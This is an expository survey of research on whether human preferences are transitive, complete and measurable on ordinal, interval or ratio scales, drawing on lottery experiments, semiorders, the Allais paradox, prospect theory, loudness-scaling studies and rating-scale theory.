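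Other researchers have looked for options more likely to produce cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used lotteries inspired by a mathematical paradox. A simple version has three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes in dollars:

- X pays 2, 4 or 9.
- Y pays 1, 6 or 8.
- Z pays 3, 5 or 7.

Lotteries X, Y and Z all pay $5 on average. If we draw a prize from each of two lotteries, X beats Y in five of the nine combinations, Y beats Z in five, and Z beats X in five. Someone who always chooses the likelier winner will therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference for some of their lotteries.

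Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity*, asked 22 people to choose between lotteries of this type, repeating each question 60 times over 30 sessions. He estimated separately how often each person made errors and how often they held each pattern of preferences. Most people's choices were consistent with transitivity, but seven people showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least part of the time.

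In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to distinguish truly cyclic preferences from cycles caused by errors. People tend to decide more slowly and make more errors when two options are close in value, so cycles caused by errors should usually include a slow choice. They count *x* as truly preferred to *y* only if, for every time limit, the person chose *x* within that limit at least as often as *y*.

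They applied this to two earlier experiments with gambles, one with 60 people and one with 30. They looked at sets of gambles where the method could identify every preference needed to check for a cycle. On average, 19 per cent of these sets in the first experiment and 14 per cent in the second contained a true cycle. The share for individuals ranged from none to half. People often accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for slightly better odds, but then preferred the first gamble to the last when they compared the two directly.

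Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that no model of transitive preferences plus noise can explain these cycles, even if the preferences vary. Their argument assumes that people choose faster when the difference in value is larger. If the adviser with three meeting places answered every question equally fast, the method would find a true cycle even though she has an order every day, because she would pick the winner of each pair twice as often as the loser within any time limit. For choices between gambles, there is good evidence that speed rises with the difference in value, so the result is the strongest sign so far that some cycles are real. The argument also assumes that preferences have strengths, which a purely ordinal account does not.

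### Coffee with a little more sugar

Transitivity applies to indifference too. If someone finds *a* and *b* equally good, and *b* and *c* equally good, an ordinal scale must give all three the same number.

Imagine cups of coffee numbered 0 to 100, each with a tenth of a gram more sugar than the one before. A woman who likes her coffee unsweetened notices only differences of more than one gram. She finds cup 0 as good as cup 10 and cup 10 as good as cup 20, but she prefers cup 0 to cup 20. If her indifference were transitive, she would also find cup 0 as good as cup 100, which has ten grams more sugar.

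R. Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to describe such judgments. In the simplest version, each option has a utility and there is a fixed threshold *t*. The person prefers *a* to *b* if *u*(*a*) is greater than *u*(*b*) + *t*, and otherwise neither is preferred. Strict preference is still transitive, because two differences that each exceed the threshold add up to one that does too. For a finite set of options, preferences have this form if nothing is preferred to itself and two conditions hold:

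- If she prefers *a* to *b* and *c* to *d*, then she prefers *a* to *d* or *c* to *b*.
- If she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, then for any other option *d*, she prefers *a* to *d* or *d* to *c*.

The second condition holds because *a* and *c* are more than two thresholds apart, so *d* can't be within one threshold of both.

In a semiorder, comparisons with a third option can reveal an order between two options that seem equally good. The coffee drinker can't tell cup 5 from cup 8. But she prefers cup 5 to cup 16, which has 1.1 grams more sugar, and doesn't prefer cup 8 to cup 16, which has only 0.8 grams more, so cup 5 must rank above cup 8. We can also infer something about distances from her answers, since a difference she notices is larger on this scale than one she doesn't. But to interpret these distances as strengths of preference, we would have to assume, as Fechner did for sensations,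 that just noticeable differences are equal steps.

Many experiments don't let people answer "equally good". A drinker who has to choose between cups 0 and 10 can only guess, so her choices will split about evenly, and small samples easily produce majority cycles by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues suspect that some of Tversky's pairs had this problem, and they recommend letting people report indifference.

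A threshold on one attribute makes indifference intransitive, but not strict preference. Tversky's rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder, adds a second attribute and can produce cycles of strict preference. Suppose an employer hires the candidate with the higher IQ unless the difference is three points or less, in which case she hires the more experienced one. Three candidates have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience, respectively. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but the third to the first because of the IQ difference.

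### Equally good or not comparable

Someone who can't choose between a job in a museum and a job in a laboratory may find them equally good, or may have no preference that compares them. Philosophers separate these cases with the small-improvement test, which makes one option slightly better, for example by adding $500 a year to the museum salary. She prefers the museum job with the raise to the same job without it. If she found the original jobs equally good, she should now prefer the museum to the laboratory, so if she still can't choose, she did not find them equally good.

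However, a threshold can produce the same answers. Suppose she notices only differences in utility of more than 1, and that the museum job has a utility of 0, the laboratory job 0.8 and the museum job with the raise 1.5. She notices the raise but can't tell either version of the museum job apart from the laboratory job in utility. A single small improvement therefore doesn't prove that the jobs are incomparable.

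A second raise provides a better test. If it is also a noticeable improvement, the second condition on semiorders requires her to prefer the museum with both raises to the laboratory, or the laboratory to the museum with none. If she has neither preference, a semiorder with a fixed threshold can't describe her preferences. A partial order can, because it keeps strict preference transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* notes that partial orders arise naturally when attributes compete. For instance, someone may prefer one job to another only if it is better in some respect and worse in none. Her hesitation alone would not tell us whether she leaves the two jobs unranked or has a preference she hasn't worked out yet.

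Forced choices don't show whether someone finds two options equally good or can't compare them. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in the UK and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, and let them avoid or postpone a choice at a cost. Someone who finds two lotteries equally good has no reason to pay this cost, since she can take either. She may also take different lotteries on different occasions without contradicting herself. Someone who can't compare them might pay to postpone the choice, although she might also do so to save effort or avoid regret.

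*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) tries to infer incompleteness from active choices instead. Most participants' preferences were close to complete and transitive. The analysis attributes direct contradictions to incompleteness, as when someone chooses A when B is available and later chooses B when A is available. Longer cycles without such a contradiction are attributed to intransitivity, and only 25 participants (16.2 per cent) had any of these cycles. But direct contradictions are weak evidence of incompleteness, since people who are indifferent or have changed their minds also make them.

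### Comparing without a common unit

Walasek and Brown (2023) write in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that everyday choices often lack a common scale of value. They imagine a university choosing between two researchers by their teaching scores and their h-index, which measures how often others cite their work. One has an h-index of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The university can compare them as researchers or as teachers. Walasek and Brown call each of these standards a "covering value", and argue that no higher standard determines whether a 22-point lead in h-index outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching.

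On this view, a person can reverse her preference without being irrational when a different standard becomes relevant. When several standards matter at once, she must either pick one or count how many standards each option wins on. Counting can lead to cycles, as with the three flats.

Their evidence is indirect. They cite research in which how much people paid to avoid pain depended strongly on how much money they had available, which would be odd if people could compare pain and money on a single scale. They also predict, as a thought experiment, that some well-known inconsistencies would disappear if experimenters told people which standard to use.

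People seem able to make some trade-offs. If the researchers' h-indices were 62 and 61, and their teaching scores were unchanged, many selectors would choose the better teacher despite the one-point difference. They have a rough sense of how much h-index better teaching is worth, even if it is too vague to decide between 62 and 40. This suggests that their preferences form a partial order that ranks many pairs of options, including some in which neither option is better on every measure.

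Criteria can also have different scale types. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) ask how anyone can combine, for example, a ratio scale with an ordinal one. Suppose restaurant P has the best food in town but is 4 km away, and restaurant Q has the second-best food and is 1 km away. If we give P's food 3 points and Q's 2, then double the points and subtract the distance, P scores 2 and Q scores 3. But if food quality is only ordinal, we could just as well give P's food 5 points, and P would then win with a score of 6.

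Hedden and Nebel describe two obvious repairs and find both problematic:

- **"Dumbing down"** treats the richer scale as ordinal too. We would then know only that Q is closer, whether the difference is 3 km or 300.
- **"Smarting up"** gives the ordinal scale extra structure, for instance by scoring each restaurant by how many others have worse food. P's food then scores 1 and Q's 0, and the same formula puts Q ahead, by −1 to −2. If a third restaurant opens with food between theirs, P's food scores 2, and P moves ahead by 0 to −1, although nothing about P or Q has changed.

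The mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that no rule for combining criteria measured on different types of scale can satisfy a set of plausible conditions. One condition is that the ranking of two options depends only on how those two score on each criterion. This fails when adding a third restaurant changes how someone ranks the first two. The theorem also requires the overall ranking to stay the same under every admissible transformation of each criterion's scale.

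Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits the ways criteria can be combined. The restaurant example suggests why they might be right. A guest may be willing to travel up to 3.5 km further for the best food than for the second-best. Her rule depends on the food itself rather than its points, so she prefers P however the points are relabelled. Additive conjoint measurement builds its scales from trade-offs of this kind. A person who can make such trade-offs can have an overall preference without starting from a common scale.

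### Choosing and pricing

A person who answers one kind of question consistently may still rank the same options differently when asked another way. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose one gamble from each pair and also to name a price for each gamble separately. One gamble in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a lower chance of a large one.

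The economists David Grether and Charles Plott used pairs like this one in 1979:

- **Safer gamble:** a 35/36 chance of winning $4, otherwise losing $1.
- **Riskier gamble:** an 11/36 chance of winning $16, otherwise losing $1.50.

Both gambles pay about $3.85 on average. If someone's price for a gamble is the sum of money she finds exactly as good as playing it, she must put a higher price on the gamble she prefers. If she prefers the safer gamble, she also prefers its price to the price of the riskier one, so the safer gamble's price must be the larger sum.

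In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 people reversed their preference every time they chose the safer gamble, by putting a higher price on the riskier one. The effect persisted when Grether and Plott used real money and careful controls, which they had suspected would eliminate it. With real payments, people who had chosen the safer gamble put a higher price on the riskier one about 70 per cent of the time. People who had chosen the riskier gamble put a higher price on the safer one only about 13 per cent of the time.

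There are three main explanations. People's preferences between gambles and sums of money might be intransitive. The payment method might encourage people to state prices that differ from what the gambles are worth to them, as Charles Holt and, separately, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra argued in the 1980s. Or people might weigh the attributes differently when they set a price. Since a price is in dollars, they may start from the prize and adjust too little for the chance of winning it.

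The payment method can't be the whole explanation, because reversals also occur when no money is at stake. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the other two explanations in 1990 by also having people compare each gamble with a fixed sum of money between their two prices. Suppose a person chooses the safer gamble but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5, and the fixed sum is $4. If she prefers the riskier gamble to $4, and $4 to the safer gamble, her choices form a cycle. If she prefers $4 to the riskier gamble, she has overpriced it. Only about a tenth of the reversals were due to cycles, while about two thirds were due to overpricing the riskier gamble alone.

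Most reversals are therefore compatible with transitive choices. They still undermine the idea of a single ordinal scale of preference that any procedure would reveal, since the person chooses one gamble but puts a higher price on the other.

### Which structure fits which finding

| Finding | Structure that fits | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Most people make no cycles among a few budgets | a single order | nothing |
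| The adviser's majority choices form a cycle, but she has an order every day | a random order | one fixed ranking |
| Small differences in sugar go unnoticed but add up | a semiorder | transitive indifference |
| Two noticeable raises still don't settle a choice between jobs | a partial order | completeness |
| Fast choices between gambles form a cycle | a lexicographic semiorder, or another rule for comparing pairs | transitive strict preference |
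| Choosing and pricing disagree | a separate order for each procedure | one order for all procedures |

Each of these structures except the cycles among fast choices can still be represented with utilities. Representing a random order also requires a probability for each possible ranking, and representing a semiorder requires a threshold. Many partial orders can be represented by several utility functions, with one option preferred to another only if every function gives it a higher utility. For the two jobs, one function could give more weight to salary and another to the work itself, and the person would have no preference if the functions ranked the jobs differently.

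## Whether people can judge how much better one option is

People who rank options often also say how far apart they are. A guest may call the fish much better than the soup, or twice as good. Taken literally, "much better" compares the difference between the dishes with some standard for a large difference, which requires an interval scale. "Twice as good" compares two amounts of goodness, which requires a ratio scale.

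The linguist Daniel Lassiter concludes from phrases like "much better" that goodness lies on an interval scale. The philosopher Andrés Soria-Ruiz concludes from "ten times better" that it lies on a kind of ratio scale. Rast (2024), in *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?*, replies that neither phrase is enough to establish such a scale, because both can be interpreted using ranks alone.

Suppose a reviewer ranks four phones and scores them from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best. Under this method, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, the best phone is "twice as good" as the third-best, because it scores 4 and the third-best scores 2. To define "much better", Rast divides the difference between two scores by the number of options and requires the result to reach some threshold, such as 0.3. With that threshold and seven phones, the best is much better than the fifth-best (7/7 − 3/7 is about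 0.57), but the third-best is not much better than the fifth-best (5/7 − 3/7 is about 0.29).

These definitions are coherent, but they probably don't capture what the guest means. If a fifth phone comes out that is worse than the other four, the best phone's score becomes 5 and the third's becomes 3, so the best is no longer twice as good as the third, although neither phone has changed. Dividing both scores by the number of phones doesn't help, because their ratio stays the same. The definitions also make the best of four nearly identical phones twice as good as the third. Rast has shown that the words are compatible with a ranking alone, but he accepts that a defender of interval scales could still appeal to the intuition that "much better" expresses an intensity that ranks can't capture.

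Rast also argues that comparisons of different things have different scale types. One runner can be 1.38 times better than another in the sense of running 1.38 times as fast, but nobody can literally mean that democracy is 1.38 times better than oligarchy. Soria-Ruiz would explain this by allowing only round numbers, but "three times better" is no easier to take literally. A single choice can also mix scale types, as in the earlier example of choosing between restaurants by food and distance.

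This seems right, and it means that a scale type established for one kind of judgment may not apply to another. Rast also rejects the argument that "better" must be cardinal because decision theory would be unworkable otherwise. The inconvenience of a purely ordinal scale is not evidence that people's judgments contain more than an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that someone can correctly judge one thing better than another even when it is impossible to measure how much better. Evidence that people can judge how much better one option is has to come from asking them about the distances between options and checking whether their answers are consistent with each other.

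### Asking for differences and asking for ratios

Suppose a guest's liking for four dishes lies on a ratio scale, at 7, 4, 3 and 1. If we ask her for the ratio within each pair, she should give a bigger answer for 4 and 1 than for 7 and 3, since 4/1 is greater than 7/3. If we ask her for the difference, she should give a bigger answer for 7 and 3, since 7 − 3 is greater than 4 − 1. If she puts the pairs in the same order both times, she is making the same comparison whether we ask for ratios or differences.

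In 1961 the psychologist Warren Torgerson suggested that people judge the same relation between two things whether they are asked for a difference or a ratio. Early experiments couldn't test this because experimenters often had people compare everything with one fixed standard, and then a larger difference always goes with a larger ratio. To test it, an experimenter has to vary both members of the pair.

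Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, reanalysed nine experiments in which people judged both the "ratios" and the "differences" between paired items. They judged the heaviness of weights, the loudness and pitch of tones, the darkness of dot patterns and grey papers, how far east or west American cities lie, and the likeableness of adjectives. In all nine experiments, the reported "ratios" almost always increased with the reported "differences", along a roughly exponential curve, so both tasks ranked the pairs in nearly the same order.

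The main rival theory held that people compute ratios but exaggerate when they put numbers on them. Research by Stanley Rule and Dwight Curtis suggested that "seven times" might stand for a felt ratio of only 3.76. Birnbaum also tested this theory, and it fitted worse than subtraction in every experiment. It could fit equally well only if people exaggerated so much that it predicted nearly the same order of pairs as subtraction does.

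Hagerty and Birnbaum's (1978) experiment on the likeableness of adjectives, ranging from "cruel" to "sincere", was a partial exception. It was the only experiment in which a ratio model with strong exaggeration fitted better than a subtraction model. This result deserves some weight because liking is closer to preference than loudness is. However, the exaggeration required was well beyond the range Rule and Curtis had found in their own experiments.

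In 1981, however, Rule, Curtis and a colleague reported two different orders for the heaviness of weights. *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness* (Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum, 1984) investigated the discrepancy and again found a single order. Ignorance of arithmetic can't explain the single order. In *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals* (Rose and Birnbaum, 1975), people divided a line to show either the ratio or the difference of two written numbers, and the two tasks gave nearly identical data.

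A single ranking of pairs by how much better one option is than the other can't show whether people are judging differences or ratios. If scores of 1, 2 and 3 fit the judgments as differences, then scores of 2, 4 and 8 fit them as ratios, because equal steps in the first set become equal multiples in the second. Torgerson concluded that researchers have to choose between the two interpretations because they can't discover from the judgments which is right.

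Birnbaum thinks a more complicated question can decide this. We can't sensibly say how many times more easterly Philadelphia is than San Francisco, because easterliness has no natural zero. But we can sensibly ask how many times longer the journey from San Francisco to Philadelphia is than the journey from San Francisco to Denver. When experimenters asked people for ratios of differences like these, and also for the differences between them, the answers followed two distinct orders, related as real ratios and differences are. The distances recovered from the answers fitted subtraction of values on the original scale.

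Hagerty and Birnbaum reached this conclusion for the likeableness of adjectives. It suggests that people can compare two differences in liking even when a ratio of two likings means nothing to them. On this evidence, a guest could tell us more by comparing the improvement from soup to fish with the improvement from fish to pasta than by saying how many times better the fish was than the soup.

### How a ratio depends on the examples

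If people who say "twice as good" are reporting a real ratio, their answers shouldn't depend on which numbers the experimenter mentioned beforehand. *Malleability of "Ratio" Judgments of Occupational Prestige* (Hardin and Birnbaum, 1990) tested this with 50 undergraduates, who compared the prestige of occupations in pairs. The instructions gave one group example ratios from "one fourth" to "four times", and the other group examples from "one sixty-fourth" to "sixty-four times". The experimenters told both groups to use any numbers they liked.

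In the first group, the typical student judged a physician to be four times as prestigious as a trash collector. Only three of the 26 gave a higher ratio, and none went above eight. In the second group, the typical student said 64 times. Thirteen of the 24 gave exactly that number, and only two answered less than 16.

The students apparently used the examples as labels for a set of categories. Someone who sees equal steps in prestige and has the labels 1, 2 and 4 will double the number at each step. Someone with the labels 1, 8 and 64 will multiply it by 8. Since 8 is the cube of 2, the second group's ratios should be roughly the cube of the first group's, and they were.

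All students also rated the differences in prestige on a 13-point scale. Hardin and Birnbaum assumed that students had subtracted in every task, and estimated each occupation's prestige once from the difference ratings and once from each group's ratios. They set the trash collector at 0 and the physician at 10.

| Occupation | From differences | From ratios, examples up to 4 | From ratios, examples up to 64 |
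|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| College professor | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Nurse | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Police officer | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Plumber | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Factory worker | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Trash collector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The spacing is much the same in all three columns, even though the reported ratio for the most extreme pair ranged from 4 to 64. Hardin and Birnbaum conclude that prestige has an interval scale but no ratio scale. The case against a ratio scale is strong, because anyone defending one would have to choose between those ratios. The case for an interval scale depends on more assumptions. It treats the points on the difference scale as equally spaced, and it uses group averages, which can be orderly when individual answers are not. Prestige is also different from preference, since a student may know that physicians have high standing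 and not want to become one.

### Doubling and tripling

Measurement theorists have also tested whether magnitude judgments combine as multiplications do. In 1996, Louis Narens published the conditions for magnitude estimation, Stevens's method of having people assign numbers directly to their sensations, and for the related task of adjusting a stimulus until it seems a stated number of times as strong. Two of the conditions are testable, and both came up earlier with Stevens's loudness scale. Doubling and then tripling the apparent strength should give the same result as tripling and then doubling it (commutativity), and that result should match a single sixfold increase (multiplicativity).

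Suppose a listener told to make a sound "*p* times as loud" multiplies its loudness by some factor *f*(*p*), which needn't equal *p*. Commutativity then holds whatever *f* is, because *f*(2) × *f*(3) equals *f*(3) × *f*(2). Multiplicativity depends on how the listener interprets the numbers, because it requires *f*(2) × *f*(3) to equal *f*(6).

Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) tested both conditions on themselves and eight students. Each listener adjusted tones through headphones, usually from starting levels of 40 and 55 decibels, and made every type of adjustment 15 times. Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests. Multiplicativity failed in 16 of the 17 remaining tests. One listener who started at 40 decibels reached an average of 86.5 decibels by doubling the loudness and then tripling it, and 86.9 by tripling first. When making the tone six times as loud in a single adjustment, the same listener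 averaged only 81.9.

This error is too large to dismiss as imprecision. In 13 of the 17 tests, a doubling and a tripling produced a significantly louder tone than a single instruction to make it seven times as loud. Ellermeier and Faulhammer suspected that making two adjustments instead of one might add a bias, so they had two listeners first match the tone and then make the match six times as loud. The discrepancy remained. Matthias Peißner got the same result in a parallel study of brightness. Commutativity held for 8 of 11 people, and multiplicativity failed for 9 of the 10 he then considered.

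In 2005, Zimmer extended the test to fractions by asking listeners to make one tone a stated fraction as loud as another. Commutativity again held, but multiplicativity again failed. Zimmer then looked for a rule to convert the stated fractions into the ones listeners actually used, but for most of the seven participants, no single increasing function could do this.

Ellermeier and Faulhammer conclude that listeners have a ratio scale of loudness in principle, but that we can't take their numbers at face value. The second claim is secure, but commutativity alone doesn't establish the first. A listener who took "double" to mean adding a certain step of loudness and "triple" to mean adding a larger one would also pass the test, because the order of the two additions makes no difference. The result therefore fits Birnbaum's subtraction as well as it fits multiplication. Narens (2006) later offered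 a measurement-theoretic explanation of why people fail to distinguish ratios from differences in such tasks.

All of these experiments concern sensations that a person can turn up and down. To run the same test on preferences, an experimenter would need options that vary just as smoothly, such as amounts of money. Someone could name a prize twice as good as $100, then a prize three times as good as that one, and then repeat the two steps in the other order. This wouldn't work with a list of twenty restaurants, because the list may not include one exactly twice as good as a given restaurant. The loudness results don't show whether people would pass the test with money, but they do give a reason to distrust the number in "twice as good", since the listeners understood the words "two", "three" and "six" and still used them inconsistently.

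### Measuring distances with gambles

A different approach avoids asking about distances at all. In the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a person only has to choose between lotteries, and the distances between outcomes follow from her choices. Her preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two further axioms:

- **Continuity:** if she prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, then some lottery between *L* and *N* is exactly as good as *M*.
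- **Independence:** if she prefers *L* to *M*, she also prefers a lottery that gives her *L* with probability *p* and otherwise *N* to one that gives her *M* with probability *p* and otherwise *N*, for any *N* and any *p* above zero. Likewise, swapping *L* for an equally good *M* leaves a lottery equally good.

Continuity guarantees that an option ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between them, just as ice cream was exactly as good as a gamble between cake and hunger. The method for finding that gamble is called the standard gamble. Suppose a woman's best holiday is a week by the sea, with a utility of 1, and her worst is a week at home, with a utility of 0. If she finds a week in the mountains exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the sea and a 0.3 chance of home, the mountains have a utility of 0.7.

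Independence then extends the measurement to every other lottery. If a lottery gives her an even chance of the mountains or home, she can replace the mountains with the equally good gamble, which leaves her with a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the sea and otherwise home. So the lottery has a utility of 0.35, which is also the average of 0.7 and 0. Every lottery over the three holidays reduces in this way to some chance of the sea and otherwise home, and she prefers whichever lottery gives her the greater chance of the sea.

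The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we replace every utility *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, the expected utility *E* of each lottery becomes *aE* + *b*, and the lotteries stay in the same order. An interval scale is therefore enough to rank them. Rast suggests that a ratio scale is generally more suitable here, because moving the zero changes the product of an outcome's utility and its probability. But a lottery's probabilities add up to 1, so these changes add up to the same *b* for every lottery and don't affect the order.

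Other increasing transformations can change the order of the lotteries, as in this example from Rast. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is its square root. Then $800 for certain has a utility of about 28.3, and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing has an expected utility of about 22.4, so the person takes the $800. Squaring the utilities keeps the sums of money in the same order, but the certain $800 now has a utility of 800 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1,000, so the person takes the gamble.

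The holiday utilities imply that the step from home to the mountains is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times, the step from the mountains to the sea. This ratio may reflect her attitude to risk as well as how strongly she would enjoy each improvement. She may find the mountains exactly halfway between home and the sea, but demand a 0.7 chance of the sea because she hates to gamble on her holidays. Someone who enjoys gambling might accept 0.4. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, traces this objection through several decades of economics and quotes Paul Schoemaker's description of such a utility as "a compound mixture" of strength of preference and attitude to risk.

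### The Allais choices

The gambles also have to agree with one another, and in many cases they don't. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that have the following form, with the original francs converted into round sums in dollars:

| Choice | Option | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First | B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
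| Second | C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Second | D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people choose A over B, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing, and D over C, because 10 per cent and 11 per cent seem nearly the same. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $5 million at 1, and let *u* be the utility of $1 million. Someone who prefers A to B must have

*u* > 0.89*u* + 0.10, so *u* > 10/11, or about 0.91.

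Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10 > 0.11*u*, so *u* < 10/11.

No utility function fits both choices, because together they violate the independence axiom. Under this axiom, what two options share should make no difference to which one she prefers. Options A and B share an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, and replacing that shared part with an 89 per cent chance of nothing gives C and D.

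The pattern is common and doesn't depend on enormous prizes. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version with prizes of about 2,400 Israeli pounds in 1979, 82 per cent took the certain sum in the first choice and 83 per cent took the riskier gamble in the second. Allais thought that reasonable people could choose this way. Either way, the choices are a problem for measuring utility, because the first implies that the utility of $1 million is above 0.91 and the second implies that it is below 0.91.

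Kahneman and Tversky's remedy, prospect theory, keeps utilities but assumes that people don't weigh outcomes by their probabilities. They give too much weight to small chances of a prize and too little to large ones. In 1992 they estimated a typical curve for gains, on which a 10 per cent chance has a weight of about 0.186, an 11 per cent chance 0.195 and a 99 per cent chance 0.912. Option B gives a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million, so the $5 million gets a weight of 0.186 and the $1 million gets the remaining 0.726. Preferring A to B now requires

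*u* > 0.186 + 0.726*u*, so *u* > 0.68,

and preferring D to C requires 0.186 > 0.195*u*, so *u* must be below about 0.95. A utility of 0.8 would explain both choices.

The same correction changes the result of the standard gamble. On this curve, a 0.7 chance has a weight of about 0.53, so the woman who was indifferent between the mountains and a 0.7 chance of the sea would put the mountains only slightly above the midpoint. Most of what looked like a strong liking for the mountains would come from how she weighs probabilities.

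### Whether the two routes agree

If corrected gambles and direct judgments both measure strength of preference, they should give the same distances between options. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, compared the two methods for money. They derived one set of utilities from people's choices between gambles and another from their direct judgments of strength of preference. For example, someone might judge that going from $1,000 to $1,500 is as much of an improvement as going from $500 to $900.

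When economists analyse such gambles with expected utility, different questions give inconsistent utilities, as the Allais choices do. Analysing them with prospect theory gave a single consistent cardinal utility for each person's risky choices. This utility agreed well with the one measured by introspection. Abdellaoui and colleagues call this agreement remarkable, since economists had long treated introspection as worthless for measuring utility.

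The agreement is the best evidence in favour of reading a corrected utility as a strength of preference. It also partly answers the objection about risk, because some of what looks like a dislike of gambling may be distorted weighting of probabilities, which the correction removes. But money is a favourable case, because it already comes with numbers and people can adjust it in steps as small as they like. Anyone who treated equal sums as equal improvements would get matching utilities from both methods, so the agreement is more informative the further the utilities depart from a straight line. The agreement also may not hold for restaurants or jobs, where people have no ready-made numbers to rely on.

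### Ordering differences without numbers

Gerasimou proposes a model for people who can compare strengths of preference but can't quantify them. His example is a parent who prefers School A to School B more than she prefers School C to School D. We usually represent this by differences in utility. If the utilities form an interval scale, there must be an exact number *r* such that the first preference is *r* times as strong as the second. Gerasimou considers this precision obviously unrealistic.

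A defender of interval scales could answer that the parent needn't know *r*, because an observer could work it out from many rougher comparisons. But this works only if the parent has enough schools to compare, and Gerasimou's objection that cardinal models need an unrealistically rich set of options is harder to answer. With the four desserts discussed earlier, even a perfectly consistent person's comparisons did not determine the numbers.

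Gerasimou's model assigns a number to each pair of options, with higher numbers for stronger preferences between the two. Any relabelling that keeps the pairs in the same order represents the judgments equally well. The model keeps the earlier conditions on the order and reversal of steps, but replaces the condition on adding steps with what Gerasimou calls lateral consistency. If someone prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, her preference for *a* over *c* must be at least as strong as either of the other two, but it need not equal their sum.

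The person who compared cake, ice cream, toast and going hungry shows what this allows. If she insisted that going from toast to cake was a bigger improvement than going from hunger to ice cream, no utilities could represent her judgments, but Gerasimou's model can:

| Improvement | Number for the pair |
|---|---|
| hunger to cake | 6 |
| toast to cake | 5 |
| hunger to ice cream | 4 |
| hunger to toast | 3 |
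| toast to ice cream | 2 |
| ice cream to cake | 1 |

Every longer step has a higher number than the shorter steps inside it, so lateral consistency holds. We could replace the 6 with 600 without misrepresenting anything she has told us.

This makes the model more realistic about what people can report, but it also lets more mistakes go unnoticed. Someone who gave these answers might have made a mistake that a model based on utility differences would reveal. We also can't add the numbers for two of her improvements to find out whether together they outweigh a third, as we could if the numbers were differences in utility.

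Gerasimou suggests that, besides using questionnaires, an observer could judge which preference is stronger by how often someone chooses one option over another, how quickly she does so, or how much effort she makes to get it. Such data can test his model, because the measure has to put the pairs of options in an order that satisfies the model's conditions. But the measures may disagree. A parent might choose School A over School B every time, yet take longer over that choice than over one she makes less consistently. The model would then rank the strengths of her preferences differently depending on which measure was used.

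Gerasimou also applies the model to dividing goods between people. If nobody finds two steps equally large, each person's improvements among the same four houses can be numbered 1 to 6, as the desserts were. Suppose Ana's preference for the first house over the second is numbered 5, Ben's is numbered 2, and each must get one of the two houses. His rule gives the first house to Ana, and neither person has to state a utility. However, the rule assumes that a 5 counts equally for everyone, even though someone who hardly cares where they live has the same six numbers as someone who cares a great deal.

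## What ratings on a numbered scale measure

A diner who rates three restaurants 5, 7 and 9 out of 10 seems to say that the third is as far above the second as the second is above the first. Whether the equal gaps in her ratings reflect equal differences in her opinion depends on how she chose the numbers.

### From an impression to a number

*Scaling of Ratings* (Brown and Daniel, 1990) describes rating as two processes. A person first forms an impression of how good something is compared with other things of its kind. She then chooses a number based on her own standards for how good a thing must be to earn it. Two guests who enjoyed a meal equally can give it an 8 and a 6 because one has stricter standards. A researcher who sees only these ratings can't tell whether the guests differed in their enjoyment or their standards.

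Often only the ends of the scale have labels, such as "very bad" and "very good", so the guest has to set her own standards. She decides what would deserve a 1 or a 10, perhaps by thinking of the worst and best restaurants on the list or among all those she has visited, and then divides up the range between them. If she gives a 1 early on and later comes to a far worse restaurant, she has to give that one a 1 as well, so her bottom grade covers a wider range of quality than the others. Brown and Daniel recommend showing people a preview of the full range of items before they start rating.

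The other items on the list also affect how she divides the range. The psychologist Allen Parducci put this into a formula in the 1960s. According to his range-frequency theory, people compromise between dividing the range into equal steps and using each number about equally often:

*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*

*J* is the judgment, from 0 for the worst item to 1 for the best. *R* is the item's position in the range, (*s* − *s*min)/(*s*max − *s*min), where *s* is how much the person likes the item, and *s*min and *s*max are how much she likes the worst and best items. *F* is the item's position in the ranking, (rank − 1)/(*n* − 1), where the worst of *n* items has rank 1. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and experimenters often find that it is near one half. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rating is 1 + 9*J*.

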